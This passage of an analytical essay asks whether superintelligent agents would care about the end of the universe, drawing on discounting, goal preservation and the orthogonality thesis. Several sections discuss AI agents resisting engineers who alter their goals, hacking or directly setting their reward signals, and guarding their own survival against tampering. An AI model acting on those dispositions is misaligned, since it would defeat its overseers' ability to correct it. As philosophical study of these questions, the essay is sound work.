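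The claim about the end of the universe also requires that the true morality treat the end as unimportant. Häggström's examples don't support this premise. The Ten Commandments don't mention heat death, and hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, would make the end matter a great deal. Häggström cites a passage in a later book by Bostrom about an agent that holds this view and so has reason to turn as much matter as it can into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Like the Total agent, it would want to keep producing for as long as physics allowed, though it would produce something different.

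### Indifference to Tuesdays

Rationality may limit how an agent can treat different times, whatever the agent wants. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, described a man who cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He would rather face agony on a future Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day, although when a Tuesday arrives he minds pain as much as anyone. Parfit thought this preference irrational. If he was right, a goal that ignores everything after noon today seems suspect too, and a fully rational Errand agent might have to care about later times as well. Becoming more rational would then move agents towards caring about the distant future.

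Bostrom answers that Parfit's man may be irrational without being unintelligent, since he could still be excellent at predicting and planning. Danaher called this "a dubious definitional game", because someone really good at planning would find the attitude hard to keep up. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, retells an example from the philosopher Sharon Street that shows why. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified that day and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Since she will remember the plan on Tuesday, she also has to plan against her own attempts to evade them.

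Hortense's preferences are incoherent because they reverse when Tuesday arrives. Street also described a coherent version, in which someone feels pain on Tuesdays but calmly accepts it. The Errand agent is more like this second person. At one o'clock it still cares only about whether the coffee arrived by noon, so its earlier and later preferences don't conflict. The need for coherent plans therefore gives it no reason to care about the afternoon, let alone the heat death. Criticising its goal requires Parfit's stronger view that some preferences are irrational even if they are coherent. Changing the goal also requires the agent to be moved by that criticism.

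### Goals that an agent has to learn

Petersen thinks that a demand for coherence can do more than this when an agent has to learn its goal. Even "maximise paperclips" is hard to code, because it isn't obvious whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a world with no paper left to clip. If programmers can't settle every such question in advance, the agent must work out the answers itself. But learning requires a standard of correctness, and whatever standard the agent uses seems to be its real goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The agent adjusts its goals and beliefs until they fit together, and any of them can be revised.

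Petersen then extends the argument to ethics. Because software can split and copy itself, the agent will see no sharp line between its own future selves and other successors that carry on its goal. It will also see no sharp line between its past selves and the humans who designed it, so it must make its goal cohere with theirs. The designers' goals are not sharply separate from other people's, so the agent must eventually make its goal cohere with everyone's. Petersen suggests that ethical reasoning is plausibly just this process of forming one's own goals by finding coherence among the goals of all creatures.

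He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He allows an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as maximising paperclips of a given alloy, shape and size. He also accepts that coherence alone may not be enough, and cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering.

The step from the designers' goals to everybody's is the hardest to accept. An agent could treat its designers' wishes as evidence of what they meant by "paperclip" and ignore their wishes about everything else. Similarly, people can learn that natural selection shaped them to reproduce without concluding that they ought to have as many children as possible.

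If Petersen is right, learning would make an agent care about the end of the universe roughly as humans do. An agent built to make paperclips, for instance, might conclude that only useful paperclips count. It would then want people who use paperclips to exist for as long as possible, and would start worrying long before the heat death, when the last habitable planets were becoming too cold to live on.

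### Whether intelligence includes judging goals

So far "intelligence" has meant skill at reaching goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual argument that AI threatens humanity uses the word in two senses. Its premises are the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. They accept both premises, but think the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. They think only a general intelligence like the human kind would escape human control. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

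Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who finds good ways to carry out orders, and general intelligence to a commander who must keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a child may decide that winning is not the point. They then imagine a superintelligent Go program. According to the usual warnings, it could work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill all humans to improve its chances, but it would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary that the program could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

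A similar idea leads people to hope that a superintelligence would see the end of the universe in perspective. If a mind can step back from a game to look at its whole situation, perhaps it can also step back from all its goals and see how little they matter.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could consider any thought that humans can, but points out that it would not have to accept them all. Intelligence includes the ability to reject falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. To an agent that wants only to win at Go, "better" means "leading to more wins", so the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it is false when both lead to the same number of wins. The Final-state agent could likewise understand the sentence "the end of the universe is unimportant" and reject it.

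One might object that this defines "better" in the agent's favour. Häggström replies that an agent needs a criterion to compare goals, and until it changes its goal, that criterion is the goal it already has. If a paperclip maximiser considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will judge the options by which leads to more paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an agent couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worthier. Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been paperclips, but something like "paperclips, until something worthier turns up". He admits that this answer is partly circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal, which the Moral Realism Tall Order would deny.

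As Müller and Cannon point out, humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and many definitions of superintelligence seem to include this ability. But the ability doesn't determine how often an agent will use it or what the agent will want afterwards. Häggström, crediting Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal moving through a space of possible goals until it comes to rest. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the goal could come to rest almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, there is only one resting place. There might also be a few resting places, or the goal might never settle. Even if all superintelligences ended up with the same goal, the end of the universe would be unimportant to them only if that goal gave it no weight.

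### Why an agent would protect its goal

An agent that can rewrite its own program could change its goal deliberately. Suppose the Total agent expects to make 10^40 paperclips. It could turn itself into an agent that is content with whatever exists, but then it would stop at the million it has already made. The Total agent decides by counting paperclips and gives no weight to how content it would be afterwards, so it keeps its goal. Bostrom expects most intelligent agents to keep their goals for the same reason.

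He lists some exceptions. An agent might adopt a new goal so that others will trust it, or because others care about what its goals are. Its goal might also include coming to value something, such as compassion. Häggström gives an extreme case in which a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it agrees, the captor will create and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser agrees because that leads to more paperclips.

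Another of Bostrom's exceptions could produce real indifference to the end of the universe. Storing and processing a complicated goal uses resources, so an agent may do better to delete any part that is very unlikely ever to affect a decision. An agent with several concerns might delete the one about the end of the universe if it were convinced that it could not influence the end. But it would have to be extremely confident, because deleting that concern would save little memory. Even if the chance that the concern will ever be useful is one in a billion, deleting it is a mistake when the expected benefit of using it would be more than a billion times the value of the resources saved.

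An agent also has a reason to protect its goal only while it has something left to achieve. At one in the afternoon, the Errand agent no longer gains anything by keeping its goal, so it would not resist an engineer who made it want paperclips forever. The Total agent would resist an engineer who tried to replace its goal with an errand. So, other things being equal, it is easier to make an indifferent agent care about the distant future than to make a concerned one stop caring.

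### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals because doing so helps to achieve them. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The argument for preserving goals appeals only to means-rationality. But they say that abandoning a goal does not make an agent fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

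Suppose the Total agent loses interest in paperclips at midnight. It still never neglects a goal that it has at the time. Before midnight it does everything the paperclip goal requires, and afterward it no longer has that goal, so letting the factories rust is not a mistake.

One commenter in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* suspected that the debate was only about words. The commenter wrote that people should fear an agent whose desire for something incompatible with human values is like Gandhi's desire to avoid murder, whether or not anyone calls that desire a goal. Someone who opposed murder as Gandhi did would presumably refuse a pill that would make him a willing murderer tomorrow, even though he would have no regrets after taking it.

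For an agent that maximises expected utility, the commenter seems to be right. To rewrite itself at midnight, the Total agent must choose to do so beforehand, while it still ranks its options by how many paperclips they lead to, and rewriting itself would rank near the bottom. The timing problem matters more when a goal changes without the agent choosing it, or when an agent only looks for means to its present goals and doesn't rank whole histories. In those cases the problem removes a reason to expect goals to stay the same, but we can't use it to predict what they will become. An agent that drifts away from paperclips might end up caring about nothing, or about the last second of time.

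### Goals that no longer fit the world

An agent can also lose its goal by learning that the world is not what it thought. A missionary who wants to save souls and then concludes that souls do not exist has no obvious way to pursue that goal. AI researchers call this an ontological crisis, because the agent's ontology, its inventory of what exists, no longer contains the things its goal refers to. In a footnote citing de Blanc (2011), Bostrom says the agent might translate its goal into the new ontology.

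The Final-state agent is the most at risk of the four, because a proof that time has no last moment would mean its goal referred to nothing. It might translate the goal into caring about the arrangement that matter settles towards, or about the state of things after 10^100 years. With the first translation, it would want paperclips that never decay, but with the second, it could let them all fall apart a day after the deadline. If it found no translation acceptable, it might give every possible history the same utility and become indifferent to everything.

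In that last case, a discovery about the universe would have made its end unimportant to the agent. But the change would have come from a fact about time and from how the goal was worded, not from any insight into what matters, so the Errand agent could learn the same fact and still deliver the coffee.

### Altering the reward

Many AI systems learn from a reward, a number that a training program raises when they do well. An agent may find an easier way to raise the number than doing the task. Petersen gives the example of a machine that is rewarded when its camera shows a large pile of paperclips. It might learn to point the camera at photographs of paperclips. A machine able to redesign itself could bypass the camera and set the reward directly. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach's "Lebowski theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, is the idea that a superintelligence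 would alter its own reward rather than do hard work.

This holds only for agents that want the reward itself. The Total agent wants paperclips, so it gains nothing by tampering with the counter. But training with rewards might produce an agent that wants them. Petersen suggests using several different signals, which might be harder to fool at once, but he thinks this is less likely to help with an agent that can rewire itself.

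An agent that has secured its reward could still care about the end of the universe, even though it may seem like the serene mind people imagine when they say a superintelligence wouldn't. Suppose the reward cannot rise above 1 per second, and the agent wants the largest possible total over time. Once it has fixed the signal at 1, it can increase the total only by making the signal last longer, and every extra billion years adds about 3.2 × 10^16 points. After solving every other problem, it would therefore still have to work on its own survival. A power cut or an engineer's tampering would end the signal, and if the agent survives both, the end of the universe will end it. The effort involved would not deter the agent unless it lowered the reward.

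Other goals that involve reward lead to different behaviour. An agent that cares only about its reward at this instant would care even less about the future than the Errand agent does. If the goal is a high total in a certain memory cell, the agent could write the largest number that fits. It would then care about the end of the universe only if its goal also required the number to stay there.

### What competition would favour

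The goals that are common in the world can change even if no agent changes its own, because agents with some goals may multiply while others die out. The philosopher Nick Land holds that agents which pursue survival and power as means come to pursue them as ends. Armstrong describes how this might happen in a single agent. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at whatever the gunman demands, and he suggests that something like a human mind would soon adopt those demands as its own aims, as hostages with Stockholm syndrome do. An agent that had to fight constantly for survival might come to value survival in itself, and the end of the universe would then be the worst thing that could happen to it. But an agent able to protect its goals would have good reason to prevent this change in its values, since time and resources spent on survival for its own sake are no longer available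 for its original goal, such as making paperclips.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that competition favours patient agents. Suppose two groups start with the same resources, but one reinvests everything and grows by 3% a year, while the other consumes a little more and grows by 2%. After a thousand years, the patient group has about 17,000 times as much as the other. If each group passes on its goals faithfully, agents that care about the distant future, like the Total agent, will eventually outgrow those like the Discounting agent and control nearly everything.

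This requires a long contest between rivals with different goals. Bostrom also considers a singleton, a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which could be as impatient as it liked without losing ground. The outcome also depends on what the competition rewards. Armstrong suggests that people could expose societies of AIs to many different evolutionary and social pressures to produce a wider range of goals.

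Competition also acts on what agents do, and very different goals can lead to the same behaviour. The Total agent saves resources to make more paperclips later, the Final-state agent saves them for the last moment, and an agent that values its own survival saves them to stay alive. All three would do well. Competition would favour agents that can delay the end of the universe or survive it, if either is possible. But if the end is unavoidable, no agent will have descendants afterwards, so no attitude to the end can give an agent an advantage by helping its descendants survive.

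## How an agent's goal weighs the distant future

The Total agent and the Discounting agent both want paperclips and nothing else. They differ only in how much a paperclip counts when it comes late. The utility of either agent is a weighted sum over the years:

U = w(0) × n(0) + w(1) × n(1) + w(2) × n(2) + …

n(t) is the number of paperclips the agent makes in year t, and w(t) is the weight its goal gives to that year. For the Total agent, every weight is 1. For the Discounting agent, the weights shrink by about 1% a year, which is enough to make it ignore the end of the universe when it plans.

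### Exponential discounting

The usual way to discount is to multiply a reward's weight by the same factor γ, between 0 and 1, at every step, so that w(t) = γᵗ. In *Universal Intelligence*, a proposal for measuring the intelligence of any machine, Legg and Hutter (2007) give an example with γ = 0.95. A reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 now if it is ten steps away, and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. They call 1/(1 − γ) the agent's effective horizon, which here is 20 steps, and say the agent will not plan much further ahead than that. This is only a rule of thumb, because if the reward is the same at every step, 36% of the total discounted reward still lies beyond step 20, though only 0.6% lies beyond step 100.

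Which of two plans is better can depend on how far ahead an agent looks. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per step with one that explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the explorer has 36 points and the other agent has 90, but after 1,000 steps the explorer leads by 936 to 900. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, exploring is the worse plan, and it becomes the better one only if γ is above about 0.998, which corresponds to a horizon of about 600 steps.

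The Discounting agent has a yearly discount factor of γ = 1/1.01 and a horizon of about 100 years. Relative to a paperclip made now, a paperclip made in 100 years has a weight of 0.37. The weight falls to 0.00005 after 1,000 years and to about 10^(−43 million) after ten billion. If the agent expects to make a million paperclips a year forever, preventing an end of the universe that is a century away would be worth 37 million present paperclips to it. Preventing an end a thousand years away would be worth about 4,800, and preventing one ten thousand years away would be worth much less than one.

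The Discounting agent would not wait for even a very large reward if it were far enough in the future. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a civilization could do up to 10^30 times as much computing with the same energy if it waited about 1.4 trillion years for the universe to cool. The Discounting agent would not give up one unit now for 10^30 units more than about 6,900 years away, because 1.01 multiplied by itself 6,900 times is about 10^30.

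An agent that discounts the future exponentially would give little weight to the distant future even if it expanded into space. If it spread outwards at a fixed speed, the volume it controlled would grow with the cube of time, but the discounting would eventually outweigh this growth. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the discounted value of each year's output would peak after about 300 years and then fall.

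So while the end of the universe is remote, it hardly ever affects the Discounting agent's decisions. But if the agent were still running a century before a collapse, the collapse would be one of its main concerns.

### Hyperbolic discounting

Hyperbolic discounting uses the weight w(t) = 1/(1 + kt), so the yearly rate of decline is lower further into the future. With k = 0.01 a year, a hyperbolic agent is at first nearly indistinguishable from the Discounting agent.

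| Time from now | Weight, exponential at 1% | Weight, hyperbolic with k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| 100 years | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 years | 0.00005 | 0.09 |
| 10 billion years | 10^(−43 million) | 10^−8 |
| 1 trillion years | 10^(−4.3 billion) | 10^−10 |

After a trillion years, the hyperbolic weight is still about one ten-billionth. A gain of 10^30 at that date is therefore worth 10^20 now, and the hyperbolic agent would sacrifice almost anything for it. That agent would organise its whole existence around the far future, which the other agent would ignore completely, even though their weights differ by no more than half a percent over the next decade.

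An exponential discounter would also wait if its rate were low enough. The gain of 10^30 after 10^12 years breaks even when e^(r × 10^12) = 10^30, which gives

r = ln(10^30) / 10^12 ≈ 7 × 10^−11 a year.

At this rate, the weight an agent gives a paperclip halves for every ten billion years the paperclip lies in the future. The Discounting agent's rate is more than a hundred million times too high.

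### Discounting because of danger

An agent may also give less weight to later outcomes because it might not survive to bring them about. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness, except that our effects on later people are less certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) shows that a society's chance of dying out each year, given that it has lasted until then, acts as a discount rate in its expected utility.

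Suppose the Total agent has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year. It then has only a 37% chance of surviving a century, so it weighs a paperclip made now against one made in a century just as the Discounting agent would in perfect safety. But the Total agent's discounting is instrumental. It results from the risk of destruction, which the agent will try to reduce.

If both agents make one paperclip a year and face the same 1% risk, the Total agent can expect to make about 100 paperclips, while the Discounting agent values its future output at about 50. Cutting the risk to 0.1% raises these figures to 1,000 and about 91, and cutting it to 0.01% raises them to 10,000 and about 99. Each tenfold cut in risk multiplies the Total agent's expected output by ten, while the Discounting agent soon has little left to gain from safety. A patient agent in danger can therefore look impatient, but it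 will act more patiently as it becomes safer.

To gain from waiting a trillion years, the Total agent would have to bring its yearly risk below the same 7 × 10^−11. It could guard against rivals and design faults, but perhaps not against vacuum decay, and nobody knows how likely that is. The risk to the agent is a reason to discount only what depends on its survival, so it would have no reason to discount paperclips from a factory that could run without it.

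### Reasons to expect patience

Sandberg and colleagues think advanced civilizations would probably have very long time horizons, partly because a mature civilization that has spread through space has probably minimized the risks to its existence and can also predict the future better. This is a good reason to expect less discounting for risk, but it wouldn't lower a discount rate that is part of the goal itself. Even if the Discounting agent were perfectly safe and foresaw everything, it would still care about a paperclip in 1,000 years only 0.005% as much as about one today.

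They also point out that interstellar travel and enormous engineering projects take so long that impatient civilizations might never attempt them. The civilizations that act on the largest scales would then be patient ones. This is another selection effect, but it favors less patience than the argument needs. A civilization that discounted at 0.001% a year would still give a weight of 0.37 to the results of a project lasting 100,000 years, roughly the time light takes to cross the galaxy. Yet its discount rate would be more than 100,000 times too high for the trillion-year wait.

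Another suggestion is that advanced civilizations have "seen it all" and would learn little by staying awake in the present era, so a civilization that wants knowledge would lose little by waiting. The Total agent wants paperclips rather than knowledge, and waiting would mean giving up the paperclips it could make in the meantime.

One argument is that it makes sense to discount the prices of goods but perhaps not value itself, such as well-being. Even if this is right about how an agent ought to weigh the future, it would make an agent patient only if the agent cared about being right on such questions. That depends on whether moral knowledge changes what an agent wants, which is disputed.

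These arguments make patience a reasonable guess about civilizations that started with mixed and changeable goals. They don't show that intelligence removes a discount rate from a goal that contains one. Sandberg and colleagues mostly treat a civilization as a single agent, and they acknowledge that its members would have to overcome differences in their time preferences before all agreeing to sleep for a trillion years.

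### When the rate is uncertain

An agent might not know which discount rate to use. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) that this uncertainty favours the distant future. He was writing about uncertain future interest rates and problems that last for centuries, such as climate change. He averaged the weights that the possible rates produce, not the rates themselves.

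Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The average rate is 3%, at which £1 in a century is worth about £0.05 now. But at 1% it is worth £0.37 and at 5% less than £0.01, so its expected value is about £0.19. A single rate of 1.7% would give the same answer. For £1 in a thousand years, the equivalent single rate is 1.07%, because the 5% case contributes practically nothing to the average. In general, if rate r_j has probability p_j, the average weight is

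A(t) = Σ p_j × e^(−r_j t)

and as t grows, the term with the lowest rate becomes almost the whole sum. Weitzman concludes that the lowest possible rate governs the far future, however improbable it is.

Now suppose an agent has to learn what its designers meant, as Petersen imagines. It is 99% sure they wanted it to discount at 1% a year and gives a 1% probability to no discounting. After a trillion years, the average weight of a paperclip is 0.01, so the agent would wait that long for a gain of 10^30. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* reaches an even more extreme result for rates of this kind, which express a preference about time itself. In that model, if there is even an infinitesimal probability that the rate is close to zero, the expected harm from climate change approaches infinity.

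My example assumes that a paperclip made today is worth the same under both possible goals. Another way of comparing the goals would give a different result.

Suppose instead that both goals have the same total weight, and that the patient goal's weight is spread evenly over 10^100 years. Each year then has a weight of only 10^−100, so even a gain of 10^30 is not worth waiting for.

The uncertainty also has to last. Weitzman notes that if interest rates tend to return to a normal level, the result can hold for events centuries away but fail for events millennia away. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), which uses two centuries of American interest rates, likewise finds that distant events should be discounted at a lower rate when the uncertainty persists. An agent unsure of the discount rate in its own goal might ask its designers. If they answered "1%", its uncertainty would end, and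 it would effectively ignore the end of the universe in its plans.

Uncertainty about danger works in the same way, and it can produce the hyperbolic curve exactly. Suppose the Total agent faces a constant yearly risk but doesn't know its size. Its average estimate is 1%, and the possible values follow an exponential distribution, so small risks are more likely than large ones. Its chance of surviving t years is then 1/(1 + 0.01t), the same formula as before. Surviving is also evidence that the risk is low, so after a century the agent's estimate would fall to 0.5%. An agent whose behaviour fits a hyperbola may therefore have no preference about time.

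### Preferences that reverse

Under exponential discounting, the relative weight of two dates stays the same as they come closer, but under most other rules it changes. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give the example of an agent that discounts by 1/(1 + t), with t in days, and must choose on Tuesday between a payoff of 16 that day and one of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the agent values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it wants to wait. On Tuesday, it values the 16 in full and the 30 at only 15, so it takes the 16.

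Such reversals can stop an agent from acting on something it cares about a great deal. Suppose the hyperbolic agent from the table can secure the gain of 10^30 by starting a project, which costs one unit if it starts today and 0.9% more for each year of delay. Since the agent gives next year a weight of 0.990, waiting a year lowers the cost, as valued today, to 0.999. The cost valued this way is lowest if the project starts in 12 years, but when that date arrives, the same calculation favours waiting another 12 years. An agent that never noticed the pattern could keep postponing the project for about 5,000 years, until the cost exceeded the benefit.

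An agent that did notice would have a motive to control its later selves. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could rewrite its discounting as 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10. These are the same values as on Monday, so the agent waits. This change would also make the hyperbolic agent in the table more and more patient. It would discount the coming year by about 1% at first, by 0.1% after 900 years and by about one part in a million after a million years. Legg and Hutter discuss a similar rule, with weights of 1/i² at step i, under which the distance an agent looks ahead grows in proportion to its age. They find this appealing because a person aged k seldom plans for more than about the next k years.

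If the agent could not rewrite itself, it might try to bind its later self by reducing that self's intelligence, resources or information. The later self might then follow the old plan because it knew that a more capable mind had made the plan. Miller and Yampolskiy admit that this is dangerous and that it fails if the earlier self cannot foresee the situations its later self will face. The earlier self surely couldn't foresee all of them over a trillion years.

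They also argue that an AI whose utility function emerged unpredictably would almost certainly have inconsistent preferences, because most forms of discounting produce them. But the share of possible formulas that produce inconsistency doesn't establish how likely it is, since training or design might favour some formulas over others. An agent with one fixed utility function over whole histories, like each of the four example agents, has consistent preferences. The hyperbolic agent doesn't, because its weights depend on how far a date is from today, so its utility function in effect changes every day.

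### Clock time and experienced time

The effect of a discount rate of "1% a year" also depends on whether years are measured by the calendar or by the agent's own experience. Suppose a mind runs a million times faster than a human one. If it discounts by the calendar, its horizon is a century, which it would experience as 100 million years. If it discounts by its own experience, its horizon is a century of subjective time, which would pass in about 53 minutes. It would then give almost no weight to tomorrow, which would be about 2,700 subjective years away.

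But a mind that discounts by experienced time can make any wait shorter for itself by slowing its thinking. Sandberg and colleagues also give this as a reason for patience: a civilization that paused or hibernated would experience little or no delay before even a very remote reward. At a discount rate of 1% per experienced year, an agent would accept the gain of 10^30 if it experienced the trillion years as less than about 6,900. To do that, it would have to slow its thinking by a factor of about 150 million. It would also need something to guard it, since it would still be in danger while it hibernated.

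If the same goal discounts by calendar time, sleeping makes no difference. So the same 1% discount rate can make an agent indifferent to the distant future or lead it to sleep until that future arrives, depending on how the goal measures time, which a designer might never have thought to specify.

Relativity also complicates the calendar version, because clocks run at different rates near a black hole or at close to the speed of light. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent bound by a rule about elapsed time might travel fast just to change how much time passes for it. A copy sent to another solar system could return younger than the original and disagree with it about what to do next.

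### Undiscounted sums over endless time

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey opposed discounting the future at all. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), on how much of its income a nation should save, he assumed that later enjoyments count as much as earlier ones. He called discounting them "ethically indefensible" and a result of weak imagination. Sidgwick's reasoning supports him, since a pleasure doesn't seem any less pleasant because it comes later.

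One drawback of this view is that people today may have to give up a great deal. In Ramsey's own example, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple model with a 5% return on investment, in which a discount rate of 3% leads to saving 40% of output and a rate of 0.1% leads to saving 98%.

The problem is worse for the Total agent. People gain less from each extra pound as they grow richer, which limits how much they should save, but the Total agent values its trillionth paperclip as much as its first. Suppose metal that it invests in new factories grows by 5% a year. The agent will always do better by waiting another year before making paperclips. If the universe has a last day, it will invest until just before then and turn everything into paperclips. If there is no last day and the growth never stops, it will wait forever and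 make none. Sandberg and colleagues call a similar problem the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Their civilizations escape it because the universe eventually stops getting colder, after which they gain nothing more by waiting.

Another difficulty is that if time is endless, the totals may be infinite. One paperclip a year forever and two a year forever both add up to infinity, so a simple sum doesn't favour either. Ramsey avoided this by assuming a highest possible rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and adding up how far each year falls short of it. If a society approaches Bliss quickly enough, the total shortfall is finite, and the best plan minimises it.

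Later economists compared running totals instead. Under the overtaking criterion, one plan is at least as good as another if, from some date onwards, its running total is never lower. By this test, two paperclips a year beats one, but the criterion cannot rank every pair of plans. For example, suppose one factory makes one paperclip in year 1 and two in every later odd year, while another makes two in every even year. Their running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 over the first six years, and the lead keeps changing every year after that.

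Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, describes the usual choice as one between favouring the present and accepting an incomplete ranking. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, had shown that a few simple conditions on a utility function over an infinite future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that a utility function cannot treat all generations equally if it is continuous, so that similar futures get similar numbers, and always gives a higher number when one generation gains and none loses.

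An agent that prefers more paperclips cannot both count all years equally and give nearly equal utilities to histories that match for long enough. Suppose a history has a single paperclip, made in year 1, and we move it to year 2, then to year 3, and so on. If all years count equally, the utility never changes. But the later the paperclip comes, the longer the history matches one with no paperclips, so their utilities must become nearly equal. One paperclip is then worth no more than none, which contradicts the assumption that more is better. A defender of equal treatment can reply that requiring this kind of continuity already assumes that the remote future hardly matters.

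None of these results requires an intelligent agent to ignore the end of the universe. They don't determine how strong the impatience must be, and a rate of 10^−20 a year would barely reduce the trillion-year gain. The difficulty also arises only when time is endless. If physics allows the Total agent only a finite number of paperclips, its sums are finite and it can rank every plan without discounting. But an agent that gave any probability to making paperclips forever would face infinite expected utilities again.

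### Reading a discount rate off short-term behaviour

An agent's behavior over days or years is a poor guide to how it weighs the distant future. The usual mistake at this step is to estimate a discount rate from that behavior and extend it to the end of time. In the table, the exponential and hyperbolic agents differ by less than half a percent over ten years, and an observer would have to detect that difference to predict which of them would sacrifice everything for an event a trillion years away. Even among exponential discounters, the rates that separate those who would wait from those who wouldn't are too low to measure. At ten times the break-even rate, an agent would refuse the gain of 10^30, yet its weights would fall by less than one part in a hundred million over a decade.

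Choices about money are especially misleading evidence of an agent's goal. Ramsey warned against confusing the discount rate for money with the one for utility. Anyone who can borrow and lend at 5% will value £100 today the same as £105 in a year, however patient they are. The Total agent would also require the extra £5, because it could invest £100 today and buy more steel in a year, so we could infer the interest rate from its choice but nothing about its goal.

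A person can also use different discount rates for different purposes. In a talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, before his paper on saving, Ramsey was willing to discount the distant death of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) quotes him as adding, "Nor is the present less valuable because the future is blank." The economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggests that Ramsey used his personal rate in the talk and a rate for public decisions in the paper. Someone who had heard only the talk would have misjudged how he thought a nation should save.

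Changing an agent's circumstances can help show whether it discounts the future because of its goal or for instrumental reasons. If it becomes more patient when the interest rate falls or when it is safer, at least part of the apparent discounting was instrumental. Any discounting that remains may belong to the goal, but a short test can't distinguish an exponential decline from a hyperbolic one. The same caution applies to discount rates measured in language models. Predicting an agent's attitude to the end of the universe requires knowing the rule that determines how much weight its goal gives to each future time, and many such rules are compatible with a sample of its choices over a few years.

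## What the goal counts and whether it can be fulfilled

Two agents can both want as many paperclips as possible, give every year equal weight and still disagree about whether the end of the universe matters. The goal might be to maximize the number of paperclips ever made, the number in existence year after year, or the number left at the end.

### One universe, three plans

Suppose the universe will end in 1,000 years and an agent can choose among three plans. Under the quick plan, it makes a million paperclips a year, each of which rusts away after ten years. Under the durable plan, it makes half a million a year that never rust. Under the third plan, it waits until the final year and turns all its metal into 800 million paperclips at once. The table shows how each plan scores under four goals, assuming the coffee arrives on time in every case.

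| What the goal counts | Quick plan | Durable plan | Last-minute plan | What the end is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All paperclips ever made (Total agent) | 1 billion | 500 million | 800 million | A limit |
| Paperclips in existence each year, added up over the years | about 10 billion | about 250 billion | under 1 billion | A loss |
| Paperclips at the last moment (Final-state agent) | 10 million | 500 million | 800 million | The whole point |
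| One coffee by noon today (Errand agent) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |

Each of the three paperclip goals favours a different plan. The Total agent's score can never fall, so the end of the universe only stops it from rising. Once its factories have closed for good, the agent no longer cares when the universe ends. An agent that adds up the paperclips in existence each year still has a lot to lose at that point, because under the durable plan one extra year with every factory shut would add 500 million to its score.

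If the goal were to maximize the average number of paperclips in existence per year, the agent might want the universe to end sooner. Once its paperclips started rusting and their number fell below the average so far, every further year would lower the average.

The physicist Max Tegmark suggests in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that, quantum effects aside, a truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. The Final-state agent has this kind of goal. Tegmark adds that physics may have no well-defined end of time, and that particles arranged in the right way earlier would typically not stay that way.

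Tegmark's own examples of clear everyday goals suggest that his requirement is too strict. One of them is driving a car to its destination legally, but a parked car looks much the same whether or not it ran a red light on the way. A rule that scores whole histories can be just as definite as one that scores endings, and it doesn't require a last moment. One could reply that if physics is reversible, the exact positions and speeds of all particles at the end would record everything that had happened, so the Total agent's goal could be rewritten as an enormous list of preferred endings. But the agent would care about those endings only as records of how many paperclips it had made.

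Tegmark also gives entropy as an example of something nobody would want an AI to maximise. Entropy is roughly the disorder of a system. It rises by itself in a closed system and leads to heat death if gravity plays no part. Heat death would completely fulfil the goal of an agent that wanted as much entropy as possible at the end of time, and the agent might not have to do anything to bring it about.

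### A goal with a ceiling

The Total agent values each paperclip as much as the one before. An agent with bounded utility has a ceiling, and its gains shrink as it gets closer. A simple example is

U = 1 − e^(−N/N0)

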